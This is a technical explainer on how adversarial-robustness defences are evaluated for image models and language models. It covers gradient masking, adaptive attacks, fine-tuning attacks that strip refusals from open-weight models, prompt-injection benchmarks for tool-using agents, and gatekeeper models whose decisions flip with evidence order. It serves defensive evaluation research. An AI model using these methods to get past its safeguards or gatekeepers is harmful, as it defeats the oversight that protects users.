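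A stronger attack can also appear weaker because it optimises one thing and the evaluator measures another. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked EMS-YOLO, a network that locates objects in photographs. Their attacks lowered the network's total confidence in its detections, but Kang and Baek measured the damage with mean average precision, a standard accuracy score. Without an attack, the score was 0.528. Ten steps of PGD removed 29% of the detections and cut the score to 0.042. A stronger attack, 100 steps of Auto-PGD, removed 89% of the detections but cut the score only to 0.056. Kang and Baek argue that the gradients were sound, partly because more steps removed more detections. The difference between the two attacks' scores may also be noise, since the score without an attack varied by up to 0.03 between runs.

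A black-box attack shouldn't beat a white-box one, because the white-box attacker could run the same attack. When Square does better than PGD, as it did on the unstable TRADES networks, the gradients are probably misleading. But PGD can also do worse because it took too few steps, and running it for more steps is a quick way to check.

When PGD finds no adversarial example, Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the radius to check whether it missed one. If the defence is random, though, some of the errors may not be caused by the perturbation. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a classifier for handwritten digits whose accuracy fell below 50% after a few thousand random perturbations. The classifier's own randomness caused these errors; it misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time.

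A larger radius permits every change that a smaller one does, so raising it can't make a competent attack less successful. The attack's success rate can stay level if it has already reached 100%, or appear to fall if the evaluator uses the wrong measure. On EMS-YOLO, when the radius rose from 2/255 to 8/255, the share of detections that PGD removed fell from 75% to 29%, but the loss of precision grew from 59% to 92%.

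The size of the drop in accuracy at a larger attack radius is more informative than whether accuracy drops. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, attacked 11 published CIFAR-10 defences with PGD at two radii. When the radius doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, nine of them lost 26 to 34 points of accuracy. Another, Feature Scatter, lost only six, falling from 67.5% to 61.5%. An evaluator who checked only whether accuracy fell would have passed it, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 39% at 8/255.

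### An unlimited attack on a ballot reader

Against an attacker with no limit, a classifier should score 0% unless it gives every image the same label or its outputs are random.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found a striking failure of this check in networks that had no defence at all. They trained six types of classifier to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a US paper ballot. For each classifier, they attacked 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles that it had classified correctly. These are the results for a ResNet-20 whose training data included ambiguous marks:

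| Attack | Accuracy at radius 4/255 | Accuracy at radius 16/255 | Accuracy with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.1% | 66.8% | 48.0% |
| PGD | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| Auto-PGD | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| Auto-PGD with a different loss | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first three attacks used cross-entropy loss, and their scores show several warning signs. PGD left 16.6% of the images correctly classified even when it could turn any pixel from black to white. Auto-PGD did worse at larger radii, and with no limit it did worse than a single-step attack.

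Very large raw scores had reduced the cross-entropy gradient to zero, as in one of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested. For one image, the network's raw scores were about 49 for "marked" and −49 for "blank". Mahmood and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy loss with the difference between the two raw scores, whose gradient doesn't vanish when the scores are large, and Auto-PGD then succeeded on every image.

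A second ResNet-20, trained only on clear marks, did even worse on the check: PGD and Auto-PGD left it 100% accurate at every radius, even with no limit. But the repaired attack still left it 100% accurate at 8/255 and 92.1% accurate at 32/255. This network had masked gradients and, as far as anyone has shown, real robustness at small radii. A failed check proves that the attack is unreliable, and only a better attack can show how robust the model is.

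### A defence that passes all five checks

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of signs of gradient masking might not cover every case, but defence papers used it as a checklist. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight such papers and offers a counterexample to the checklist, Parametric Noise Injection (PNI).

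PNI adds fresh random noise to numbers inside the network, usually the weights:

$$\tilde v_i=v_i+\alpha_i\,\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Here $v_i$ is an original weight, σ reflects how widely the weights in that layer vary, and training adjusts the strength $\alpha_i$ of the noise. The network is also adversarially trained. Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise, then attacked both versions at a radius of 4/255. EOT averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise.

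| Network | No attack | One step | One step with EOT | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 78.12% | 61.72% | – | 50.94% | – |
| Adversarial training and PNI | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.64% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise appears to add almost ten points of robustness, but with EOT, the noisy network does six points worse than the one without noise. Popovic and colleagues tested five ways of adding the noise at two radii. In all ten cases, PNI beat the network without noise by 1.2 to 12.5 points under PGD and lost to it by 2.7 to 8.3 points under PGD with EOT. A vision transformer showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

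PNI probably passes the checklist because its noise weakens PGD without stopping it. PGD was still more than ten points stronger than the one-step attack, so the order of the attacks looked normal. The five signs are good at detecting attacks that fail badly, but they can miss an attack that is only partly weakened.

The counterexample depends on the original PNI paper's claim that the defence passes all five checks, which Popovic and colleagues didn't repeat on their own networks. Masking explains only PNI's advantage over the baseline, and the remaining 44.5% presumably comes from adversarial training. Because the attack restarted five times, the noisy network may have had extra chances to make a random mistake, so it is safer to say that PNI adds nothing than that it does harm.

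Failing one of the five checks is therefore strong evidence of a faulty attack, but passing them all is only weak evidence of robustness. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 of 100 new defences have inflated scores, and that 28 of those 70 fail at least one check, as do two of the 30 sound defences. Then 28 of the 30 defences that fail have inflated scores, but so do 42 of the 70 that pass. Passing lowers the chance of an inflated score only from 70% to 60%. The imbalance will be similar whenever sound defences rarely fail and many unsound ones pass.

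### Planting an adversarial example

A more demanding check is to put an adversarial example where the attack should find it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this by replacing the last layer of the trained defence. Unlike a control with an untrained network, this keeps almost everything that training may have done to the gradients. For each test image, the procedure is:

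1. Create many altered copies of the image. Some lie well inside the attack radius, and one or more lie exactly on its edge.
2. Run all the copies through the defence, stopping before the last layer, and record the numbers that would enter that layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, "inside" and "edge". Rescale its weights so that its raw scores cover the same range as the original network's.
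4. Check that the new layer classifies every copy correctly. If it doesn't, skip the image.
5. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the unaltered image. The classifier calls this image "inside", so every edge copy is an adversarial example within the permitted radius.
6. Try about as many random changes as the attack tried, to see how hard the task is.

Step 4 usually succeeds because the last layer of a typical network receives hundreds of numbers. In that many dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any set of a few hundred points into two chosen groups.

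The attack's test score is the share of images on which it succeeds. Interpreting this score requires the random search in step 6. If one random change in 100 is adversarial, 100 random tries will succeed on 63% of images, so a gradient attack that scores 70% is only slightly better than random search. The planted examples should be rare enough that random search almost always fails.

Some defences also use a detector to reject inputs that look suspicious, so a successful attack must change the label and avoid rejection. Zimmermann and colleagues use two tests for such defences. In the regular test, they plant only examples that the detector accepts. But the detector may rarely reject anything in this artificial task, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. In the inverted test, they plant examples that the detector rejects, and the attack has to find one. An attack that ignores the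 detector should fail at least one of the tests.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the tests to 13 published defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11. Zimmermann's team found serious faults in the original evaluations of the other two and broke both defences with stronger attacks. The stronger attacks that broke the defences passed the tests.

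Passing is still only a minimum requirement. The planted examples come from random points on the edge of the permitted region, and the new layer only has to separate them from the rest, so they may be easier to reach than the original network's adversarial examples. A two-class task can't reveal every problem that a loss function might have with ten or 1,000 classes. Skipped images could bias the score if the attack works better on the images that remain. Some defences, such as those that classify by comparing likelihoods under a generative model, also have no simple last layer to replace.

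### Finding the cause of a failed attack

The planted-example test can show that an attack is too weak, but it gives no reason. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, take the opposite approach. They leave the defence as it is, monitor the attack, and match each sign of trouble with a remedy:

| Problem | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is exactly zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
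| Unstable loss | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 points very close to the image | EOT, or averaging over nearby images |
| Discarded success | The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a different image that doesn't fool the model | Return the best image found |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps still produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a different step size |
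| Poor substitute | The image fools the simplified model used to build the attack, but not the real defence | A substitute or loss that covers the whole defence |
| Dead end | An attack with no limit fails | A different loss |

Pintor and colleagues were the first to describe attacks discarding images that had fooled the model, a problem that turned out to be common. The PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last image it reached, even if an earlier one had succeeded. Fixing this only requires keeping a record of the best image.

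The indicators would have detected the ballot reader's zero gradients before the main attack began, but they detect only known problems. Suppose the loss rises gently in one direction and jumps sharply in the other, where the adversarial examples are. PGD gets a clear gradient, follows it to the edge of the permitted region and stops improving. The first five indicators would look normal. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack may still succeed when no indicator is triggered. The planted-example test doesn't require knowing why an attack fails, and it also works for attacks that use no gradients, so it complements the indicators.

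Gomes tried to measure masking on a continuous scale. Two of the measures worked best. One is the cosine similarity between the changes made by a one-step attack and by PGD, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The other compares the changes after successive PGD steps in the same way. Low values mean that the first gradient was a poor guide to where PGD ended up, or that PGD kept changing direction. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

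| Network | One step | PGD | AutoAttack | Similarity, one step and PGD | Similarity, successive PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Training on one-step attacks, failed run | 73.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Training on PGD attacks | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 | 0.31 |

Feature Scatter stands out from the nine published defences that showed no signs of masking, whose one-step similarity was between 0.65 and 0.77. But the undefended network has the lowest values in the table, and its gradients are not masked, since PGD breaks it completely. The measures detect a strongly curved loss surface, whatever its cause. They are therefore useful only for networks that already appear robust, and only in comparison with a trusted network of the same architecture, because Gomes found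 that the values may also depend on the architecture.

### Why adaptive attacks decide

All these checks test whether an existing attack is working. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers have tuned existing attacks only against existing defences, so the attacks may do badly against a new one. The evaluator has to work out why the new defence stops them and then design an attack based on that reason.

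*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes adaptive attacks on 13 defences. One was k-Winner-Takes-All, a discontinuous activation function that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. In the original evaluation, its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. That evaluation also included a black-box test, which built adversarial examples on a separately trained copy of the network and tried them on the original. Such attacks are often weak, so this one's failure to beat the white-box attacks was weak evidence against gradient masking.

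The team first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. They then plotted the network's output along a line starting at an unaltered image. The output stayed nearly level, jumped, and levelled off again, even though the image changed by at most 0.1%. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are the largest, which switches the network to a different set of active units. The gradient describes only the current plateau and doesn't show where the next jump is.

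This suggested that the attack needed gradients from a much wider area. The team averaged the gradients at 20,000 random points around the current image, with a typical distance of 8/255 per pixel value, and took 100 steps this way, which required two million gradients per image. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The second result showed that the defence had destroyed the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

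Another of the 13 defences gave no clear warning signs. It rejects an image if adding random noise changes the network's raw scores too much. Its creators reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks, and they had also tested it with EOT. But PGD makes the network unusually confident in the wrong answer, which the detector picks up. The new attack instead altered the input until its raw scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these attacks, and none when the attack also averaged over the noise.

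The team broke or seriously weakened all 13 defences, although the creators of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single method would have worked on every defence. A successful adaptive attack is conclusive, since anyone can check that the altered image stays within the radius and fools the model. How strongly a failed attack supports a defence depends on how much effort went into the attack.

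A formal certificate can show that robustness is real, because it gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound. If a verifier proves that 38% of images are safe and the best attack leaves 45% correctly classified, robust accuracy is between 38% and 45%. If the two bounds meet, they give the exact robust accuracy under that threat model. A wide gap is harder to interpret, because either the attack or the proof method may be too weak.

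A robustness certificate covers only the stated norm and radius, and the software that produces it can be wrong. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that tests with the SoundnessBench benchmark revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

### Automated attacks on defences

Designing an adaptive attack takes skill and time, so researchers have tried to automate it with AI agents. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini, Rando and others, measures how many defences an agent can break on its own. Talluri reports that one agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code, and that with a stronger language model the figures were 54% and 21%. Talluri describes agents as four to six times better on the exercises, but the ratio for the stronger model is about 2.6.

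Agents have become much better at long programming tasks since 2025, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do. An agent's successful attack shows that a defence is broken just as well as a person's does, because the altered images are just as easy to check, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the defence is robust. It is especially weak if the agent breaks only a small share of the defences that people can break.

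Auto-ART, Talluri's open-source toolkit, automates the checks. Before running compute-heavy attacks, it looks for three signals: a large gradient, a gap between white-box and black-box results, and sensitivity to noise. It reports masking if at least two exceed their thresholds. Talluri says this detects 92% of cases, or 11 of the 12 known examples in the test. But Talluri chose the gradient threshold to reach that rate on known examples, apparently the same 12, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on new defences.

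The gradient signal is questionable. Talluri calls it FOSC, the name of the measure that Li and colleagues used to monitor TRADES, but Talluri's formula gives the average length of the gradient, not an estimate of how much further the loss could rise. Talluri treats values above 0.1 as suspicious, so a network whose gradients have vanished completely, like the ballot reader, would score zero and not be flagged.

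Checks can also raise false alarms. Auto-ART's gradient signal flagged two of ten leaderboard models, including one called Wong2020Fast. Gomes had tested a model of the same name and found nothing unusual, with accuracy of 49.5% under PGD, 42.5% under AutoAttack and 0% with no limit on the size of the change. Talluri treats the flagged models' low robust accuracy as consistent with unreliable gradients, but a network that is simply easier to attack could also have larger gradients.

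### An order of checks, from cheap to costly

An evaluator can save a lot of computing by starting with the checks that need only a few images. If one of them fails, the next step is to repair the attack and repeat the checks from the beginning, because the repaired attack may have faults of its own. The checks for random defences and ensembles come in the middle of the sequence, since they require extra attacks but no new methods.

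| Check | If it fails | If it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the published scores across attacks and radii. For a randomised ensemble, also calculate the single-member cap. | At least one attack is too weak. A score above the cap is certainly too high. | The scores are consistent, but they could all be too high. |
| Look for zero gradients and unstable losses on a few dozen images, and try the attack on an untrained network. | The attack or the code probably needs repair. | The attack has gradients to follow, though they may be misleading. |
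| Run an attack with no limit on the same images. | The attack is faulty, unless the model gives one answer to everything or is random. The model may still be robust at small radii. | The attack can find very large changes that work. It may still miss small ones. |
| Run the full attack while monitoring its progress. | The indicator suggests a specific repair. | None of the known faults is present. |
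| Add a gradient-free attack and random search. For a random defence, also increase the number of draws per gradient and attack a fixed-seed twin. | The lowest valid score replaces the old one. A much lower score for the twin shows dependence on randomness, which may be partly real protection. | Masking is less likely, but random outputs can also defeat gradient-free attacks. |
| Plant adversarial examples and run the same attack. | The attack is too weak to support any claim about this defence. | The attack can find some adversarial examples despite the defence's trained layers. |
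| Design an adaptive attack, preferably with people who didn't build the defence. | The new, lower score is the best available upper bound. | The claim has survived a serious test, and its strength depends on how hard the attackers tried. |
| Compute a certificate, if a method exists for the model. | Nothing follows, because the proof method may be too weak. | The certified share of images is safe within the stated norm and radius, provided the verifier is correct. |

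## Do evaluations of language-model defences make the same mistakes?

Defences for language models try to stop a model from answering harmful requests, or from obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in content such as a web page. Evaluators usually score them by attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their goal. This score has the same weakness as robust accuracy, because it measures only the attacks that were tried, and a stronger attack might succeed much more often.

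### What changes with text

When an attacker brightens a pixel by 1%, the gradient roughly predicts the effect. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so an attacker can't change it by such small amounts. A language model converts each token into a row of numbers, and an attacker can compute gradients for those numbers, but the gradients describe tiny changes and replacing a token is a large one. Gradients are therefore a poor guide even when no defence masks them, and a person writing prompts by hand may do better than a gradient attack. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a warning sign of gradient masking in image models, but may be very weak evidence of it in language models.

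Language models also normally sample each token, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Evaluators can make the model always take its most probable token, but the servers may still introduce small differences. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) repeated identical security tests through commercial interfaces, and the verdict changed in 13.8% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

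Scoring is also harder than for a classifier, whose label is either right or wrong. Evaluators have to decide whether a page of text is harmful, and they often use another model, called a judge, to do it. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* uses a judge that agrees with people on 80% to 100% of answers, depending on which model wrote them. If a judge misses a fifth of the harmful answers and makes no other mistakes, a true attack success rate of 50% is measured as 40%.

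### Safeguards against fine-tuning

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model (train it further on a small dataset), which can stop it from refusing harmful requests. Two safeguards from 2024 were meant to survive such training. RepNoise pushes the model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise. Its creators reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) tries to remove knowledge that could help someone build weapons, then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The test for TAR uses multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%.

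Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the original attacks on the released models with the original code. Almost their only change was to shuffle the fine-tuning data, using five seeds per attack. The original evaluations had used a fixed order. RepNoise's code had shuffling switched off, and TAR's code enabled it, but a software library could silently disable it.

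Shuffling alone changed the conclusions about both defences. TAR's creators had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised the exam score to about 45%. In the new runs, all three attacks raised it above 60% with the best of five seeds, close to the score of the model without the safeguard. For RepNoise, the worst of five runs produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended one at two of the three training settings. In both cases, the published scores lay within the range of the new ones, so they were correct reports of runs that happened to favour the defence.

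Qi and colleagues then ran the same attacks with a widely used training program instead of the defenders' own code. The attacks became more consistent and generally more successful, and RepNoise was about as vulnerable as the undefended model. The defenders' attack on RepNoise had mistakenly also trained the model to reproduce padding, the filler that makes all examples equally long. 75.3% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train the safeguard and to attack it.

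The seed in these experiments belongs to the attacker's fine-tuning run, so the defender cannot control it. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the defence's worst result over several seeds. An attacker can fine-tune five copies of the model and keep the most harmful one. Selecting the best of several runs is a valid attack, although the same practice makes a defence look better than it is when researchers use it to choose which results to publish.

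Averaging over different attacks can also hide a failure. TAR's main result was an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of one method on one dataset. Two of the 28 used a technique that largely defeated the safeguard. If two attacks raise the exam score to 65% and the other 26 leave it at 25%, the average is only 28%.

Exam scores also depended on how the questions were presented. An early version of TAR scored about 25% when evaluators compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o pick out the answer from its full reply. The score rose above 45% without any fine-tuning, so the model still had much of the knowledge it had supposedly forgotten. A later version of TAR did not have this problem.

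They also describe a control for claims that a model has forgotten a subject, which is to fine-tune it on unrelated data. If the knowledge were gone, this training should not bring it back. It came back with both safeguards, which suggests that they had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

### A ranking that depended on the first seed

A November 2026 comparison shows how one seed can also put the wrong safeguard ahead. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* introduces a rival to RepNoise called BECON, which tries to make harmful fine-tuning slow. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to 699 malicious questions that a judge flags as harmful after the attack. The main results came from a single seed, and RepNoise did better than BECON at four attack settings. BECON's creators repeated the two comparisons with the largest gaps, using two more seeds:

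| Attack setting | Safeguard | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| A | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| B | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| B | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

With the first seed, RepNoise led BECON by 12 points at setting A and by 25 at setting B. Averaged over three seeds, BECON led at A and the two were about level at B. Judged by the worst seed, BECON led at both settings.

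The BECON evaluation used additional seeds only for the two comparisons that BECON lost most heavily. Its wins against RepNoise in the same experiments and its two narrower losses rest on one seed, and BECON won by only about three points at the two longest attacks. A fair test would repeat every comparison. It is also unclear from the description whether the new seeds affected the training of the safeguard, the attack or both. This matters because a developer can train several safeguarded models and release the best, but can't control the attacker's seed.

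### A hash seed that changes verdicts

Chance can enter an evaluation from less obvious sources than a training run. Bounite and Iklassov studied Agent Security Bench (ASB), which tests agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools). In each of the 400 cases they used, the agent has two legitimate tools, one tool belonging to an attacker, and a hidden instruction to use the attacker's tool. The attack succeeds if the agent calls that tool.

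They ran seven openly available models on a server set up to remove all randomness. With the same settings, every rerun gave identical verdicts. They then changed only the hash seed, a number that Python normally draws at random each time a program starts. For Llama-3.1-8B, two seeds gave different verdicts in up to 17% of cases. For the other six models, the average was between 2.3% and 9.5%.

The cause was that the ASB benchmark stores tool names in a Python "set", a collection with no fixed order, so the hash seed determines the order in which they come out. Some agents tend to pick the first tool in a list, so they call the attacker's tool more often when it comes first. In the 5,439 comparisons where two different seeds produced the same tool order, the verdict was always the same.

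Many changes in individual verdicts cancelled out, so the overall attack success rate never moved by more than five percentage points for any agent. For Gemma-3-27B, two seeds gave different verdicts in 7% of cases but the same success rate, 8.2%.

Sorting the tools alphabetically makes the order repeatable but introduces a bias. In ASB, the names of all the attackers' tools start with a capital letter and those of all the legitimate tools with a small one. Computers usually sort capitals first, so sorting usually puts the attackers' tools at the top of the list. With Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded in 48.2% of cases when the list was sorted and in 29.5% when it was sorted in reverse. The order also changed the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, which was 0.4 points with one order and 12.6 points with the other.

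The same problem affects defences that use a language model as a gatekeeper. The model reads a proposed tool call with the relevant evidence and decides whether to allow it. Bounite and Iklassov gave seven such models 98 proposals and presented the evidence for each in several orders. Six of the models changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the proposals, and the seventh, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so on 7%. Repeating the same order almost never changed a decision. Of the proposals they had not allowed in the standard order, the six less stable models allowed 71% to 86% in at least one random order.

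Whoever submits a request may be able to choose that order, so testing a gatekeeper with only one order can overstate its security, just as testing a random image defence with only one prediction can. Asking three times in different random orders and accepting only unanimous answers reduced contradictory decisions from 3–47% of proposals to at most 2%. But the gatekeepers then reached no decision on 5–65% of proposals. A person would have to review those proposals, or the system would have to refuse them.

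### Null comparisons and the margin rule

ASB's sandwich defence repeats the user's task after every tool result. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the attack success rate by 4.5 points with one hash seed and by 1.8 with another. In a null comparison, the evaluator runs the same undefended agent with two seeds and compares the results as if one run had a defence. The true effect is zero, so any difference comes from irrelevant details. For Llama-3.1-8B, such differences reached 5.0 points, more than either estimate of the defence's effect.

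ASB's original paper reports 39 effects of its three prompt-based defences on 13 models, each based on a single value. Of these effects, 32 are no larger than five points. Those were different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of the published effects could be too small to interpret.

Bounite and Iklassov propose a strict rule for deciding when an effect is large enough. Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the shares of verdicts that change between two seeds with and without the defence, and let $\Delta$ be the difference in attack success rate. They attribute the effect to the defence only if

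$$|\Delta|>m_A+m_B$$

for both seeds. Each changed verdict among $n$ cases moves a success rate by $1/n$. If all the changes went in the same direction, they could therefore move the difference by as much as $m_A+m_B$, but no further. For the sandwich defence, the seed changed 44 of 400 verdicts with the defence and 59 without it, so the margin is 103/400, or 25.8 points. Effects of 4.5 and 1.8 points are far too small to pass.

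The rule is based on the worst case, in which every changed verdict moves the same way. Changes usually cancel out to a large extent, but when the sorting order changed, 84 of the 93 verdicts that changed for Llama-3.1-8B moved in one direction. The rule therefore makes sense for details that an interested party could choose, but it is too strict as a test of whether a defence has any effect. On Qwen3-32B, the sandwich defence lowered the success rate by 18.5 and 16.0 points, short of the 21.0-point margin, although the undefended rate varied by only 1.8 points over four seeds.

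Detecting smaller effects requires averaging over several runs. Bounite and Iklassov replaced Python's accidental ordering with a random order for each case, generated from a recorded number called a key. Changing the hash seed then altered no verdicts for any of the seven agents. They fixed their analysis in advance, then ran Llama-3.1-8B with and without the sandwich defence under the same eight new keys. The defence lowered the attack success rate under all eight, by 4.8 points on average. If it had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all eight going the same way would be 2 in 256, or 0.8%. Doubling this to account for the two agents tested gives 1.6%. The sandwich defence therefore has a small effect on this agent, which single runs could not separate from the influence of the seed.

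They also tested their methods on artificial defences with a known effect, much as planted adversarial examples test an attack. They made these by taking recorded runs of Llama-3.1-8B and marking a random selection of cases as failed attacks. A standard test comparing one run with the artificial defence and one without it detected a three-point effect only 29.5% of the time. Averaging six runs of each kind detected it every time. The margin rule never detected it and missed even a ten-point effect. These experiments all reused the same 12 runs, so the percentages are only rough estimates.

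### Inaction and failed runs

Five of the 18 combinations of agent and defence passed the margin rule, and in four of them the defence lowered the attack success rate. In those four, the agent called no tool at all in between 35% and 69% of the attacks that the defence stopped. ASB counts these as failed attacks because the agent didn't call the attacker's tool, so inaction raises the security score, just as a constant answer can make a classifier with chance-level accuracy look robust.

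The attack success rate equals the share of cases in which the agent acts multiplied by the success rate in those cases. The figures below separate the two for three combinations that passed the rule. Instructional prevention adds a warning to the task, and delimiters mark where the task begins and ends. Each pair gives the value without and with the defence:

| Agent and defence | Agent calls a tool | Attack succeeds when the agent acts | Attack succeeds overall |
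|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, instructional prevention | 94.6% → 40.8% | 32.8% → 11.9% | 31% → 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, delimiters | 80.8% → 44.2% | 24.5% → 26.0% | 20% → 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, delimiters | 50.2% → 82.5% | 19.4% → 33.6% | 10% → 28% |

If instructional prevention had made Mistral-Nemo-12B act less often but left it just as easy to fool when it did act, the overall attack success rate would have fallen to about 13%. Inaction therefore explains roughly 18 points of the 26-point drop. The rest may be a real gain, but the cases in which the agent still acts may also be ones where the attack is easier to resist. For Qwen3.5-9B, inaction explains the whole improvement. With delimiters, Qwen3-8B acted more often and became much easier to attack.

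Measuring success on the user's real task would often expose this problem, just as clean accuracy does for a classifier. Instructional prevention reduced Llama-3.1-8B's success on its real tasks from 50.5% to 17.0%. But Mistral-Nemo-12B completed only 2.3% of its tasks both with and without the defence. Its success rate was already too low to fall much, so this measure would not have revealed its inaction. Evaluators should therefore also report how often the agent acts.

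A damaged model can look safe for a similar reason. In the 2024 version of their paper, Qi and colleagues found that the later version of TAR scored 4.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, while the same model without the safeguard scored 74.4%. The safeguarded model often produced nonsense, even in reply to harmless questions about biology. Its score of 25% on the weapons exam could therefore mean that it had lost dangerous knowledge, or that it could no longer answer questions properly. It also answered other kinds of harmful request more often, with its rate on one benchmark rising from 4.3% to 18.8%.

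The most extreme false result came from four runs in which the model received no attacks. Bounite and Iklassov accidentally used a message format that the server did not accept, and the server rejected all 400 requests in each run. Because ASB's only verdicts are success and failure, it counted the rejected requests as failed attacks and reported an attack success rate of 0%.

Partial failures are harder to notice. With delimiters, the server rejected 64 to 71 of Mistral-Nemo-12B's 400 cases because the defence produced messages in an unsupported format. ASB reported an attack success rate of 30.0%, close to the 30.5% without the defence. Among the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the rate rose from 30.3% to 35.6% with the defence. That increase is too small to pass the margin rule, but it doesn't support the idea that the defence was harmless. Bounite and Iklassov recommend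 a third verdict, "inconclusive", for runs that fail for technical reasons.

### Adaptive attacks and placebo defences

These corrections make the score a better measure of how a defence performs against the benchmark's own attacks, but ASB's attacks are fixed and not adapted to the defence under test. Even the improvement among cases where Mistral-Nemo-12B still acted could disappear if an attacker took the added warning into account.

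In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted attacks to a dozen language-model defences against harmful requests and hidden instructions, and defeated most of them. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. These results closely resemble those of the 2018 and 2020 surveys of image defences. Qi and colleagues drew the same parallel in 2024 and called for attacks designed for each safeguard.

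Another useful control would be a placebo defence, which changes the prompt in the same way as the real defence but leaves out the part that is supposed to help. For example, it could replace a warning with a neutral sentence of the same length. Neither Bounite and Iklassov nor Qi and colleagues tested one, and the practice does not seem to be established in this field. The nearest equivalent is the null comparison, which leaves the prompt's content unchanged. It can measure how much the score varies by chance, but not the effect of adding irrelevant text.

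A placebo could settle questions that the existing results leave open. Instructional prevention made Mistral-Nemo-12B call tools less than half as often, and putting a neutral sentence in the same place would show whether the agent was responding to the warning or to any extra text. For a fine-tuning safeguard, the placebo would be a model given the same amount of additional training on ordinary data. If that model resisted the attack as well as the safeguarded one, the safeguard's special training objective would not explain the resistance.
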